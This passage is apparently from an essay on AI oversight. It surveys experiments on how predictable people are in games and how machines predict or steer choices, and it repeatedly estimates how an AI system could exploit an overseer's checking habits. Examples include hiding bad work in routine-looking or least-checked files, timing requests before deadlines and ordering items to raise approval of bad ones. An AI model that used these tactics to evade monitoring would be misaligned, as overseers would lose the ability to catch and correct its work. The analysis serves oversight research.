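Compression also detects patterns only in the player's own moves. Blum and Dutz's player always picks the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, so she is easy to beat. But if her opponent plays at random, her moves will be random too, and no program could compress them. An overseer whose checks look random on their own could be just as predictable to a system that knows what it submitted before each check.

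### Professional tennis and soccer

The students had no money at stake and little time to practise. Professional athletes have the incentive and the experience to become unpredictable, and tennis is a good test because the server has to choose a direction before every point. If server and receiver both play their equilibrium strategies, the server wins equally often whether she serves left or right. If serves to the left won more often, she would gain by serving left more.

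In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Walker and Wooders recorded about 3,000 first serves from ten major men's matches and grouped them by server and side of the court. Win rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly in only one of the 40 groups, fewer than the two expected by chance. In O'Neill's card game, the same test showed significant differences for 10 of 50 players. The tennis players still switched direction too often to be random, but less so than O'Neill's players.

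Later studies disagreed about the switching. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* reports that a broader set of matches, including women's and junior matches, passed all of Walker and Wooders' tests, but cautions that serves may still depend on earlier serves and their outcomes. In *Nash at Wimbledon*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders analyzed about half a million serves and found that both men and women switch direction too often. Some of this switching could be good strategy if a serve works better right after one in the other direction.

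The evidence for equal win rates is weaker than it first seemed. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that the two win rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in 29 of Walker and Wooders' 40 sets, but the samples were too small for most of these differences to be significant. It also examined ten of the best servers in men's tennis from 2010 to 2015, separating points that could decide a game from less important ones. It rejected equilibrium play for the ten players combined, because most of them used their best serves more often on the important points. When the researchers pooled all points, most of the evidence against equilibrium disappeared.

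The 1980 Wimbledon final shows how a player can look random on average and still be predictable on important points. From the left side of the court, John McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall. At 30–40, when losing the point would have lost him the game, he did so only 20% of the time. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving to his backhand before McEnroe had served. *Minimax Under Pressure* notes that saving the best serve for important points can be sensible, because opponents get used to a serve they see often. An overseer would show a similar pattern by checking half of all items overall but hardly any just before a deadline.

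Penalty kicks in soccer come closer to the theory. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) found that kickers and goalkeepers did about equally well with each of their options, and that their choices did not depend on earlier ones. According to *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, this independence is unsurprising because penalties are rare and different players often take them. A kicker who waits weeks between penalties has no recent kicks to balance. An overseer who answers hundreds of requests a day is more like the tennis player.

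### Arbitrary choices and reasoned ones

In all these tasks except the sports, people make arbitrary choices, with no reason to prefer one option to another. Wong and colleagues give the example of taking one carton of milk from a shelf of identical cartons. Overseers rarely choose this way. A programmer, for example, approves a change because it seems to work, or rejects one because it deletes the wrong file.

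Such decisions may be harder to predict from the overseer's earlier ones, because each depends on a new item. But they may be easier to predict from the item itself, which the system can examine as closely as the overseer can. Being predictable does not always make an overseer exploitable. For example, a system could perfectly predict an overseer who approves all good work and rejects all bad work, but it would have nothing to exploit.

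The laboratory results apply most directly when an overseer picks items for spot checks from a set that all look alike. Usually some items look riskier than others, and she checks those. A system that knows what looks risky to her could put its bad work in files that look routine, and a test of how often she alternates would not detect that weakness.

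## Experiments in which machines predict people's choices

Machines like the computer that beat Wong and colleagues' students date back to the 1950s, when David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built one to play matching pennies against people. The amount such a machine wins is a lower bound on how exploitable its opponents are.

### Penny-matching machines at Bell Labs

In the abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Hagelbarger suggests that computers that adjust to a changing environment could be valuable to the telephone industry, which has many customers with changing needs. His machine, built from relays, won a round when its choice matched the person's. It sorted each round into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last round.

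The machine kept a counter for each situation. The counter went up by one whenever repeating the last choice would have won, and down by one whenever changing it would have won. Its value stayed between −3 and +3, so old evidence soon lost its influence. The machine also stored its last two results in that situation. If it had won both times, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter three times out of four on average, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random.

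In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report that their machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53.3%), or about 6.5 net wins per 100 rounds. That is far too many to be luck, because two random players would nearly always finish within 100 wins of an even split, and the machine finished 320 above it. But the edge is small enough that a machine this good would still lose more than a fifth of 100-round matches. The share of people that a machine beats therefore depends heavily on match length, so net wins per 100 rounds is a better figure for comparing experiments.

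Shannon built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces the core of his memo. His machine used the same eight situations, but from the player's side, and stored whether she had repeated or changed her choice the last two times each one arose. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted she would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. This took 16 bits of memory, two for each situation. According to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone, the machine beat everyone who played against it.

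A short calculation shows how much a memory this small can gain. Suppose that a player changes her choice with probability p in some situation, whatever she did there before. The machine has two changes on record with probability p², and two repeats with probability (1 − p)². Guessing "change" earns 2p − 1 a round on average, and guessing "repeat" loses the same amount. Its average gain is therefore

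(p² − (1 − p)²) × (2p − 1) = (2p − 1)²

A perfect predictor would gain 2p − 1 net wins per round when p is above one half. Against someone who changes 63% of the time, which is roughly how often people alternate when they make up coin tosses, it gains 26 net wins per 100 rounds, while Shannon's machine gains about 7. Against someone who changes 90% of the time, the perfect predictor gains 80 and Shannon's machine gains 64. The cruder machine's share of the possible gain therefore rises from about a quarter to 80% as the habit gets stronger.

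The two engineers also connected their machines through an umpire machine and let them play each other for several thousand rounds. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues repeated the contest in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020). Shannon's machine won all ten games of 200 rounds, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. It was behind in three of them after 50 rounds because it had too little data to predict well. They then wrote a program that searched the whole history of a game for the longest useful match to the latest moves, and it beat both of the older machines by similar margins. A machine that plays by looking for patterns has patterns of its own, even if it makes some of its choices at random, and so does an automated overseer that decides what to check from what it has seen so far.

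Tian and colleagues added a control that tests of the Bell Labs machines lacked. Each of their 30 volunteers played 150 rounds against a predicting program and 150 against a program that chose at random. The volunteers did not know that the programs differed. The predicting program modelled how many steps ahead a player was reasoning and updated its estimate after every round. It also departed from its best guess at least 5% of the time, which made it harder to predict. It beat 27 of the 30 volunteers, while the random program's average score stayed close to zero. Because the same people played both games, the difference must come from prediction.

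### A program that switches between predictors

A rock-paper-scissors player can respond to her last move in three ways instead of two, which gives a predictor more patterns to use. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used Markov models, which predict the next event from a fixed number of recent ones. The model with a memory of two, for example, finds the earlier times the player made the same two moves in the same order as she just did, and counts what she did next. It then plays the move that beats the one it expects. If it has never seen that pair before, it chooses at random.

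Different memory lengths worked best against different people, so the program ran several models side by side. The main version had five, with memories of one to five moves. Each model chose a move in every round and received a score for it, though the program played only one of those moves. Before each round, the program added up each model's scores over the last five rounds and played the move chosen by the model with the highest total. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the one-move model had scored 2 points since the start of the game but none in the last five rounds, while the four-move model had scored 3 in those five rounds. The program therefore switched to the four-move model.

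Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds against the program, which beat more than 95% of them. The five-model version averaged 37.39 more wins than losses against 41 players, and a version with ten models and a ten-round window averaged 35.64 more against the other 11. Across all 52 players, the average was about 12 net wins per 100 rounds. Against the most predictable player, the program had 198 wins, 55 draws and 47 losses, or about 50 net wins per 100. One of the players who beat the program had 4 more wins than losses, a margin that luck could easily produce.

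The students had good conditions for playing well. They knew they were facing an AI program, had up to 40 seconds for each choice, and kept a written record of their own moves. They also had money at stake. A player who broke even would have earned 50 yuan, including the show-up fee, and each net loss cost 0.15 yuan. The average player therefore gave up between 5 and 6 yuan, and the most predictable one nearly 23. Wong and colleagues' students, who had half a second for each choice, lost points at almost exactly the same rate, about 0.12 a round. The programs and players differed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that haste was not the main reason for the students' losses.

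Switching between models may have helped less than the design suggests. For the 11 players who faced ten models, Wang and colleagues list what each model would have scored alone on the same moves. The four-move model would have averaged 47.73, compared with 35.64 for the program and 29.30 for the average over all ten models. A ten-round window is too short to identify the best model reliably, because luck typically moves a ten-round score by about 2.6 points, while the four-move model's real advantage over the average model was about 0.6 points in ten rounds. The models with the longest memories did badly, and the eight-move model would have averaged less than 10. This is to be expected with only 300 observations, because there are 6,561 possible sequences of eight moves, compared with 81 of four.

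However, these scores are hypothetical, because the students made their moves against a program that kept changing its method. If they had faced the four-move model in every round, they might have noticed what it was doing and adjusted.

### Players who adapt

Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, tested whether people adjust when a bot exploits one pattern in their play. They recruited 194 undergraduates, excluded two, and randomly assigned each of the rest to play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. The students had ten seconds for each choice, saw the result and both running scores after every round, and knew nothing about their opponent.

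Each bot tallied one kind of pattern, used the tally to predict the student's most likely next move, and played the move that beats it. Several bots tallied shifts, where a player shifts up by playing the move that beats the previous move, such as paper after rock, and shifts down by playing the move that loses to it. The bots had to keep different numbers of counts, and Brockbank and Vul used that number to measure each pattern's complexity.

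| What the bot counted | Number of counts | Students | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts from the student's own last move | 3 | 21 | Lost |
| Shifts from the bot's last move | 3 | 26 | Lost |
| Moves after each of the student's own moves | 9 | 24 | About even |
| Moves after each of the bot's moves | 9 | 28 | Lost |
| Shifts after each win, loss or draw | 9 | 22 | About even |
| Moves after each pairing of both players' last moves | 27 | 25 | Won |
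| Moves after the student's last two moves | 27 | 20 | Won |
| Shifts after each combination of last result and last shift | 27 | 26 | Won |

Of the two simplest bots, one finished behind 17 of its 21 student opponents and the other behind 22 of its 26. Only 4 of 20 students tied with or beat one of the two most successful bots, and only 4 of 26 did so against the other. Students in all eight groups reported similar effort, so those who lost had probably not given up.

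Brockbank and Vul had already measured the same eight patterns in games between pairs of people and calculated how many net wins an opponent could have gained by exploiting each one. These predictions ranged from about 40 to 90 net wins (13 to 30 per 100 rounds), but the bots' actual results ranged from about −50 to +50 (−17 to +17 per 100 rounds).

Some of the shortfall consists of wins that were never available, because the predicted gains are calculated from the best reply to past moves and so include luck. A player who chose perfectly at random for 300 rounds would still appear to give up about 15 net wins to an opponent exploiting a three-count pattern, 25 to one exploiting a nine-count pattern and 44 to one exploiting a 27-count pattern. Chance could therefore account for as much as half of the predicted gains.

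The most complex bots won about 50 points, close to the 46 expected from the games between people after allowing for chance (roughly 90 minus 44). The subtraction is crude, but it gives no sign that the students who faced these bots got rid of the pattern that was losing them points. Chance cannot explain why the simplest bots lost, because a bot that merely failed to find a pattern would have finished near zero. The students must have been exploiting these bots to push them well below zero.

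The predictions put the patterns in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.958 between predicted and actual results. Brockbank and Vul suggest that people find it hardest to drop their strongest habits. That may be true, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because there are only eight data points and the predictions rise with the number of counts partly by chance.

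### How players beat the simple bots

A bot that relies on one simple tally is easy to exploit once a player works out its rule. Suppose a student has mostly shifted up so far and has just played rock. The bot that counts shifts from her own last move predicts paper, so it plays scissors, and she can win by repeating rock. This keeps working until repeats become her most common response. The bot then predicts rock and plays paper, and she can win by shifting down to scissors. She could win almost every round this way, except when the counts are tied.

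The students did not play that perfectly, and how they won is only partly clear. Brockbank simulated 1,000 artificial players who always made the same shift from their own last move, against the bot that counted shifts from its last move. About 36% of them gained 0.2 points a round, most of the others broke even, and roughly one in ten lost every round. A fixed habit can therefore beat this bot, but only for a player who drops it when it isn't working. The real students did show more of this kind of regularity against this bot than against the one that would have exploited it. Brockbank also simulated the corresponding habit against the other simple bot and found almost no gain for any player, so the students' success against that bot remains unexplained.

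The bots' design also made them easier for the students to beat. They always played the move that beats the student's most likely move, which is not always the best reply. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 25%, such a bot plays paper and gains an average of 0.05 a round, while rock would gain 0.10. The bots also kept relying on their predictions after those stopped working, unlike Hagelbarger's machine, which chose at random in any situation where it had just lost twice. A system that returned to random play whenever it began to lose would have finished near zero against the students who beat the simple bots. The realistic range for a careful system in this experiment is therefore about 0 to +50, rather than −50 to +50.

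People have similar limits when the pattern is their opponent's. The later journal article, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), adds an experiment in which seven bots kept to fixed patterns however the students played. According to Brockbank, students quickly learned to beat bots whose next move depended only on one player's last move. They had some success against bots that based their shift on the last result, but mostly in the last third of the game and mainly in rounds after a draw. They had no success against a bot that based its shift on both the last result and its own last shift.

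Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, also found that people learned only part of the right response to an opponent's pattern. One of their programs tended to repeat its move after losing and, after winning, to switch to the move that its last one beats. Players correctly learned to repeat a winning move. After a loss, they should have switched to the move that beats their last one, but they had trouble working out which way to switch. An overseer might similarly sense that a system has found a weakness in her checking and change her routine, but not in the way that would remove the weakness.

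### What carries over to raters and approvers

Players in these games learn at once whether they have won or lost, but overseers usually don't learn right away whether their judgments were correct. A rater who prefers a wrong answer rarely hears that it was wrong, and a programmer who approves faulty code may find out weeks later or never. The students who learned to beat the simple bots could see from a running score when they were losing. Without such a score, an overseer would have little reason to change even a simple habit, because being exploited would feel the same as not being exploited. In this respect the experiments probably understate what a system could gain from simple patterns, such as a reviewer's tendency to skip the item after one she has checked.

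An AI agent that asks permission to run a command gets the answer immediately, as the bots did. A model in training learns from raters' verdicts only when the developer updates it, which can take hours or much longer. The bots also saw every move their opponents made, but in both of these cases the feedback may not show whether the overseer read the work closely.

These games resemble oversight more closely in the number of choices. A rater who picks the better of two answers, or an approver who says yes or no, has no more options than a player of these games. But unlike a player's moves, an overseer's verdicts depend mostly on the item she is judging. A system could therefore predict her verdicts far more accurately than the penny-matching machines predicted their opponents' moves and still gain nothing.

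Of the conditions in these games, opposed interests match oversight least. The rates measured in the games can apply only to items where the system would gain from work that the overseer would reject if she understood it. If one item in twenty is of this kind, a system that made 300 rounds of predictions would have about 15 chances to use them.

The inspection example gives a rough idea of how much a system could gain from a weak habit in an overseer's decisions about what to check. Hagelbarger's machine was right 53.3% of the time, 3.3 percentage points more than the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose an overseer checks a third of all items, but checks one half of them at a rate of 30% and the other half at 36.7%, and a system can tell which half is which. A bad submission in the less-checked half gains the system 1 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.10 on average, so its leverage across both halves is 0.05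 per round. If she raised both rates by 3.3 points, the gain would disappear. A habit as strong as that of the player who lost 198 rounds would take much more extra checking to cover, and selecting items at random would take less work.

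## Experiments on how many steps ahead people reason

Most of the predicting machines used a player's past moves. A system can also predict a person it has no data on if it has an estimate of how many steps of "she thinks that I think" people usually reason through. Economists have measured this in many experiments, and most people stop after one to three steps.

### The guessing game

In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. In equilibrium everyone picks 0. Even if all the others picked 100, the target would be only about 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't be above 45, and repeating the argument brings it down to 0.

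Level-k reasoning describes people who take only a few steps of reasoning. Level-0 players pick numbers at random and average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

Rosemarie Nagel published the best-known early experiment in 1995. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) lists her results with those of 23 other guessing games. Her 66 German students, in groups of 14 to 16, picked 37.2 on average. Their most common choice was 25, which was close to the winning number, two-thirds of the average. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have lost, and so would a level-3 player, because winning depends on predicting how many steps ahead the others reason.

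The number of steps ahead people reason varies by group. The average guess was 37.9 among 20 chief executives, 37.0 among 33 eighty-year-olds, 24.3 among 26 portfolio managers, and 19.1 among 136 game theorists. When the same group plays repeatedly, its average guess moves toward zero.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in the basic model believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is rarely true. Camerer and colleagues proposed a version in which players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

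f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes k steps knows the relative shares of people who take fewer, but believes that nobody takes as many as she does. Her estimate of the share who take h steps, for any h below k, is therefore

g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

With τ = 1.5, 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A two-step player believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks two-thirds of that, 26.7. A three-step player picks 23.9 and a four-step player 22.8. Each further step changes the answer less, so mistaking a three-step player for a four-step one adds little error to a prediction.

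In the 24 guessing games, the estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 but ranged from 0 to 4.9. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and half the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for new games.

They also calculated how much such a forecast would earn a player. In 22 games with mixed-strategy equilibria, the type most like inspection, players earned a total of 328 in the experiments' payoff units. Knowing how often the other players made each choice would have raised that total to 708. Relying on the cognitive hierarchy model, with τ estimated only from other types of games, would have gained 132 of the extra 380. Assuming that the others played the equilibrium would have lowered the total by 17. Across all five sets of games, the model captured between 17% and 71% of the possible gain. A system could make these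 forecasts without having seen any choices by the person it faces.

### Staying one step ahead

It is hard to infer a person's level from her choice in the guessing game, because the best guess depends on everyone in the group. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a simpler test. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The obvious request is 20, so 19 is the level-1 request, 18 is level 2 and 17 is level 3.

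The table shows what 108 economics students in Tel Aviv asked for. The last column gives the average earnings from each request against a randomly chosen student.

| Request | Level | Share of students | Share in equilibrium | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
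| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Almost all the students who asked for 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice as a chain of reasoning about the other player. Only one student described a fourth step, and those who asked for less than 17 often said they had guessed. Arad and Rubinstein also tested one variant that made 20 a more attractive starting point and another that removed the cost of going lower, but neither made people reason further.

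A predictor that knew only these shares would ask for 17 and earn 23.0 shekels on average, compared with 20.3 for the typical student. It could earn far more by learning the level of the person it faces. In one of the models that Arad and Rubinstein fitted to the data, 5% of people are at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3. The model also has an error rate of 32%, which can be read as the share of requests that people make at random. Suppose a system plays twice against someone from this population whose level stays the same. In the first round it should ask for 17, which would earn it 22.9 shekels on average. If she asks for 18 in that round, the probability that she is a level-2 player rises from 39% to 93%. The chance that she will ask for 18 again is 67%, so another request for 17 would earn the system an average of 30.3 shekels, over seven more than in the first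 round.

This works only if she does not respond to being predicted. If she realises that the system will ask for 17, she can ask for 16 and collect the bonus herself. The system then gets 17 shekels, three fewer than it was guaranteed if it asked for 20.

In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found little learning over repeated rounds, so repeating the game does not seem to make people reason much further. Under time pressure, choices came closer to the equilibrium, though they say this may be a coincidence. They suggest that people in a hurry feel less drawn to the higher requests. At least in this game, haste did not make people easier to exploit.

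A bonus in the 11–20 game costs the other player nothing, so the gains in the table are not losses to the students. Hide-and-seek, however, is zero-sum.

### Hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is close to the position of an overseer who has to choose where to look. In experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller, one player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. The other player could open one box. In equilibrium both choose at random, and the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, give the choices people actually made:

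| | First box (A) | Second box (B) | Third box (A) | Last box (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

Hiders and seekers both favoured the third box, which was neither unusually labelled nor at the end of the row, so seekers could expect to find the prize 32% of the time. The seekers gained from the hiders' predictability, and an AI system that hid its bad work where these people hid the prize would do worse than one that hid it at random.

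The seekers were just as predictable, but the hiders did not take advantage of it. A hider who knew how often seekers opened each box would have used the last one, and seekers would have found the prize only 11% of the time. Some of that advantage could be luck, since one box will always come out lowest in a sample of 62. But across four versions of the game with a prize, using different labels and people, the share of seekers who opened the last box stayed between 11% and 15%, and was 13% for all 295 seekers combined. A hider who had learned this habit from one group could have used it against the others.

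In the inspection example, a bad submission gains the system 1 − 3q on average, where q is the chance of a check. If an overseer reads one of four similar files at random, q is 25% and the system gains 0.25. If she chooses like these seekers and the system hides the fault in the last file, q is 13% and the system gains 0.61. The difference, 0.36 per round, is the system's leverage, and it is about as large as its leverage over the overseer who never checks two items in a row. However, the seekers made only one choice each, so they had no chance to learn. An overseer who learned of the faults she had missed might start to look elsewhere.

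Crawford and Iriberri explain the crowding in the third box with a level-k model. Their level-0 player, whether hiding or seeking, favours the boxes that stand out, which are the B box and the two end boxes. A level-1 hider therefore uses the third box, where a level-0 seeker is least likely to look. A level-2 seeker expects this and opens the third box, so a level-3 hider avoids it. A mixture of levels can make the third box popular with both hiders and seekers, but more popular with seekers.

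Researchers disagree about how well this explanation holds up in other games. When Crawford and Iriberri fitted their model to one version of the game and used it to predict the others, it had smaller errors than three of the four alternatives they tried. It was also the best predictor of people's first moves in O'Neill's card game. But *How Portable Is Level‐0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested whether a single description of level 0 could account for hide-and-seek and two related games with the same labels, and the results did not confirm it. Crawford replied in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018). *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* (Wolff, 2017) used four experiments to measure which boxes stand out to people, and found that the model did not explain people's choices with any of these measurements.

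It is also unclear whether people think in the steps that the model assigns to them. According to Arad and Rubinstein, the model fits the hide-and-seek data best when it places many players at levels 3 and 4. But when Stefan Penczynski studied players' arguments for their choices, he found that they did not share a starting point and that few went more than two steps past where they began.

A system with records of where people look can exploit the habit without knowing its cause. It needs to know the cause only to predict where people will look in an untested layout.

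### Whether people keep the same level

The calculation for the 11–20 game assumed that a person's level stays the same. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* by giving people two families of games. They found no correlation between a person's estimated levels in the two families, and knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning also generally failed to predict people's levels. Levels were fairly consistent across games within one family but not within the other.

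The main objection to using a person's level (how many steps ahead she reasons) to exploit her is that it may differ between tasks. A system that had worked out an overseer's level when she reviews code could not assume that she reasons equally far when she rates essays. Even within one kind of task, it would have to check that her level was stable before relying on it.

Averages over many people carry over from one game to another better than individual levels do. When Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from four sets of games and used it to predict a fifth, the predictions were only a little less accurate than when they estimated τ from the fifth set itself. A system could therefore start with the general average and adjust it as it learned about one overseer in one task. Learning about a single task would be enough for many overseers, because they do the same kind of work for months.

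The stakes can also change how many steps ahead people reason. In a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues' estimate of τ, the average number of steps, was about twice as high when players could win $4 a round as when they could win $1. The high-stakes group had only 14 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if overseers react similarly, a system that has learned an overseer's level from routine approvals will underestimate how far ahead she reasons on the items where she has most to lose.

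### Opponents that reason about the player

People's choices also depend on what they think they are playing against. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had 26 people play the same simple game under two descriptions. In one, they were told they would play hide-and-seek against four different players, and they looked for the hider behind either a wall or a tree. In the other, they chose between two slot machines, only one of which would pay out each time. They had 1.3 seconds for each choice and played 60 rounds against each opponent.

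All the opponents were really computer programs. One chose randomly, picking one option 65% of the time. The simplest learning program estimated how often the player picked each option, giving more weight to recent choices, and played against that estimate. The next program assumed the player used that simple method herself, so it predicted what she would expect it to do. The most sophisticated program reasoned one step further and also had to work out which of the two simpler methods best described her.

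When people thought they were playing hide-and-seek, they averaged 1.79 more correct choices than incorrect ones over 60 rounds. When they thought they were using slot machines, they averaged 1.28 more incorrect choices than correct ones. These averages include games against the program that chose at random, which people beat equally well under both descriptions. Under the slot-machine description, they broke even with the simplest learning program and lost to the two that reasoned about them. Under the hide-and-seek description, they broke even with the most sophisticated program and beat all the others.

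People's habits also changed with the slot machines, where they tended to repeat their last choice and to pick whichever option had just been correct. A statistical model based on past moves matched 79% to 82% of their choices with the slot machines, compared with 75% to 77% in hide-and-seek. Afterwards, most said they had looked for patterns over time in the slot machines but had tried to adapt to their opponents in hide-and-seek.

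One weakness of the experiment is that hide-and-seek always came first. Devaine and colleagues point out that practice should have helped people with the slot machines, but they could not rule out fatigue. However, fatigue should also have made people do worse against the program that chose at random, and it did not. The effect is small, at about 5 net wins per 100 rounds, but it suggests that an overseer who thinks of an AI system as a machine with fixed faults may be easier to exploit than one who expects it to respond to what she does. An overseer who expects fixed faults will look for patterns in the system's mistakes without considering what it has learned from her.

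### Playing against language models

People seem to expect more reasoning from a chatbot than from another person. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played a three-player guessing game for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and later once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share of students who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

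Practice may have caused part of the fall, because the students always played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was also the first game they played. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the difference in the average shrank from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with only 54 students this evidence is also fairly weak.

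The students who picked 0 greatly overestimated their opponents. Both models picked 50, the average choice of a level-0 player. The students still won, because any lower number wins when both opponents pick 50. Both models are now several generations old, so their choices are weak evidence of how current models would play.

The number of players matters when researchers use the game to test newer models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a version in which the model plays one round against a single human. With two players and a target below the average, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the safest choice whatever the opponent does. A model may therefore pick 0 without reasoning about the other player. With three or more players, picking 0 can lose, and a model has to predict how far the others will reason. The same test works on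 people. Barak and Costa-Gomes' students played two-player versions as well, and only 6 of the 72 picked 0 in both.

Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the language models, six said the models could reason their way to it. Another four expected the models to cooperate by picking the same number so that everyone could share the prize. Both beliefs led to the same choice in the guessing game, but they could lead overseers to act differently. An overseer who expects a system to reason strategically has reason to make her checks unpredictable, while one who expects it to cooperate may see little need to check.

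## Experiments in which machines steer people's choices

The prediction machines in the earlier experiments exploited habits that people already had, and they could choose their best move one round at a time. A steering machine also controls what a person experiences, such as which choices are rewarded or what the person sees next. It has to plan over the whole game, because it may do best by giving something up now to gain more later.

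### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built machines, which they call adversaries, to steer people's choices in three tasks. In the first, a person chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant that she had earned a cent, and a sad face meant that she had earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its objective was to get her to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it could not simply make the target pay more often.

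An adversary needs far more practice games than people could play with it, so the researchers trained it in two stages. First, they trained a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. This "learner model" predicted a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The researchers then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary each time the learner model chose the target. RLHF similarly uses a model of human responses in place of people during training.

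The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 new people. The learner model tracked each person's choices and rewards, and the adversary used the model's internal state to decide which squares would give a reward next. People chose the target 70% of the time, whereas someone who ignored past rewards and had no favourite side would have chosen it 50% of the time.

The adversary's main tactic relied on people never seeing whether the square they passed over held a reward. It first rewarded the target repeatedly until a person chose it regularly. It then "burned" the other square's rewards by placing them when she was unlikely to choose that square. If she has a 10% chance of choosing it each time, she will find only 2.5 of its 25 rewards on average. The adversary also rewarded the target less often once she had settled on it, which saved rewards for bringing her back when she strayed. In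 one simulation, the learner model tended to return to the target after finding no reward in the other square, so the adversary burned rewards right after those attempts.

Against the learner model, the adversary had reached 76.4%, so about three-quarters of the simulated gain over 50% carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those in the training data. They also warn more generally that an adversary can push the learner model into situations its training data did not cover, where its predictions may be poor. An adversary that learns only from such a model will exploit the model's mistakes along with people's real weaknesses.

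The researchers also trained an adversary against a simple program that uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. That adversary reached 73.8% against a learner model of the program and 73.4% against the program itself. These results are nearly equal, so the drop with real people probably came from the difficulty of modelling them rather than from the training method.

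An adversary is much less effective when it has modeled the wrong learner. When the adversary trained on Q-learning set the rewards for the learner model of people, that model chose the target only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

### Choosing the order of items

The second task tested whether an adversary could cause mistakes just by changing the order of items. People saw 350 shapes, one at a time, and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary learned from a model of 770 people's behavior and never saw the responses of the person being tested. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It did not put them all there, probably because people would then have had to stay alert for only a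 short time.

The 139 people who faced this adversary averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. If all the errors were presses for the rare shape, the error rate on that shape rose from 27% to 33%. Pressing the bar by habit is a little like approving requests by habit, with the rare shape as the bad request. If the comparison holds, a system that controlled only the order of its requests could raise the rate at which an overseer approves bad ones by about 6 percentage points. The averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they do not show how much the adversary would affect the least attentive people.

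### Building trust and using it

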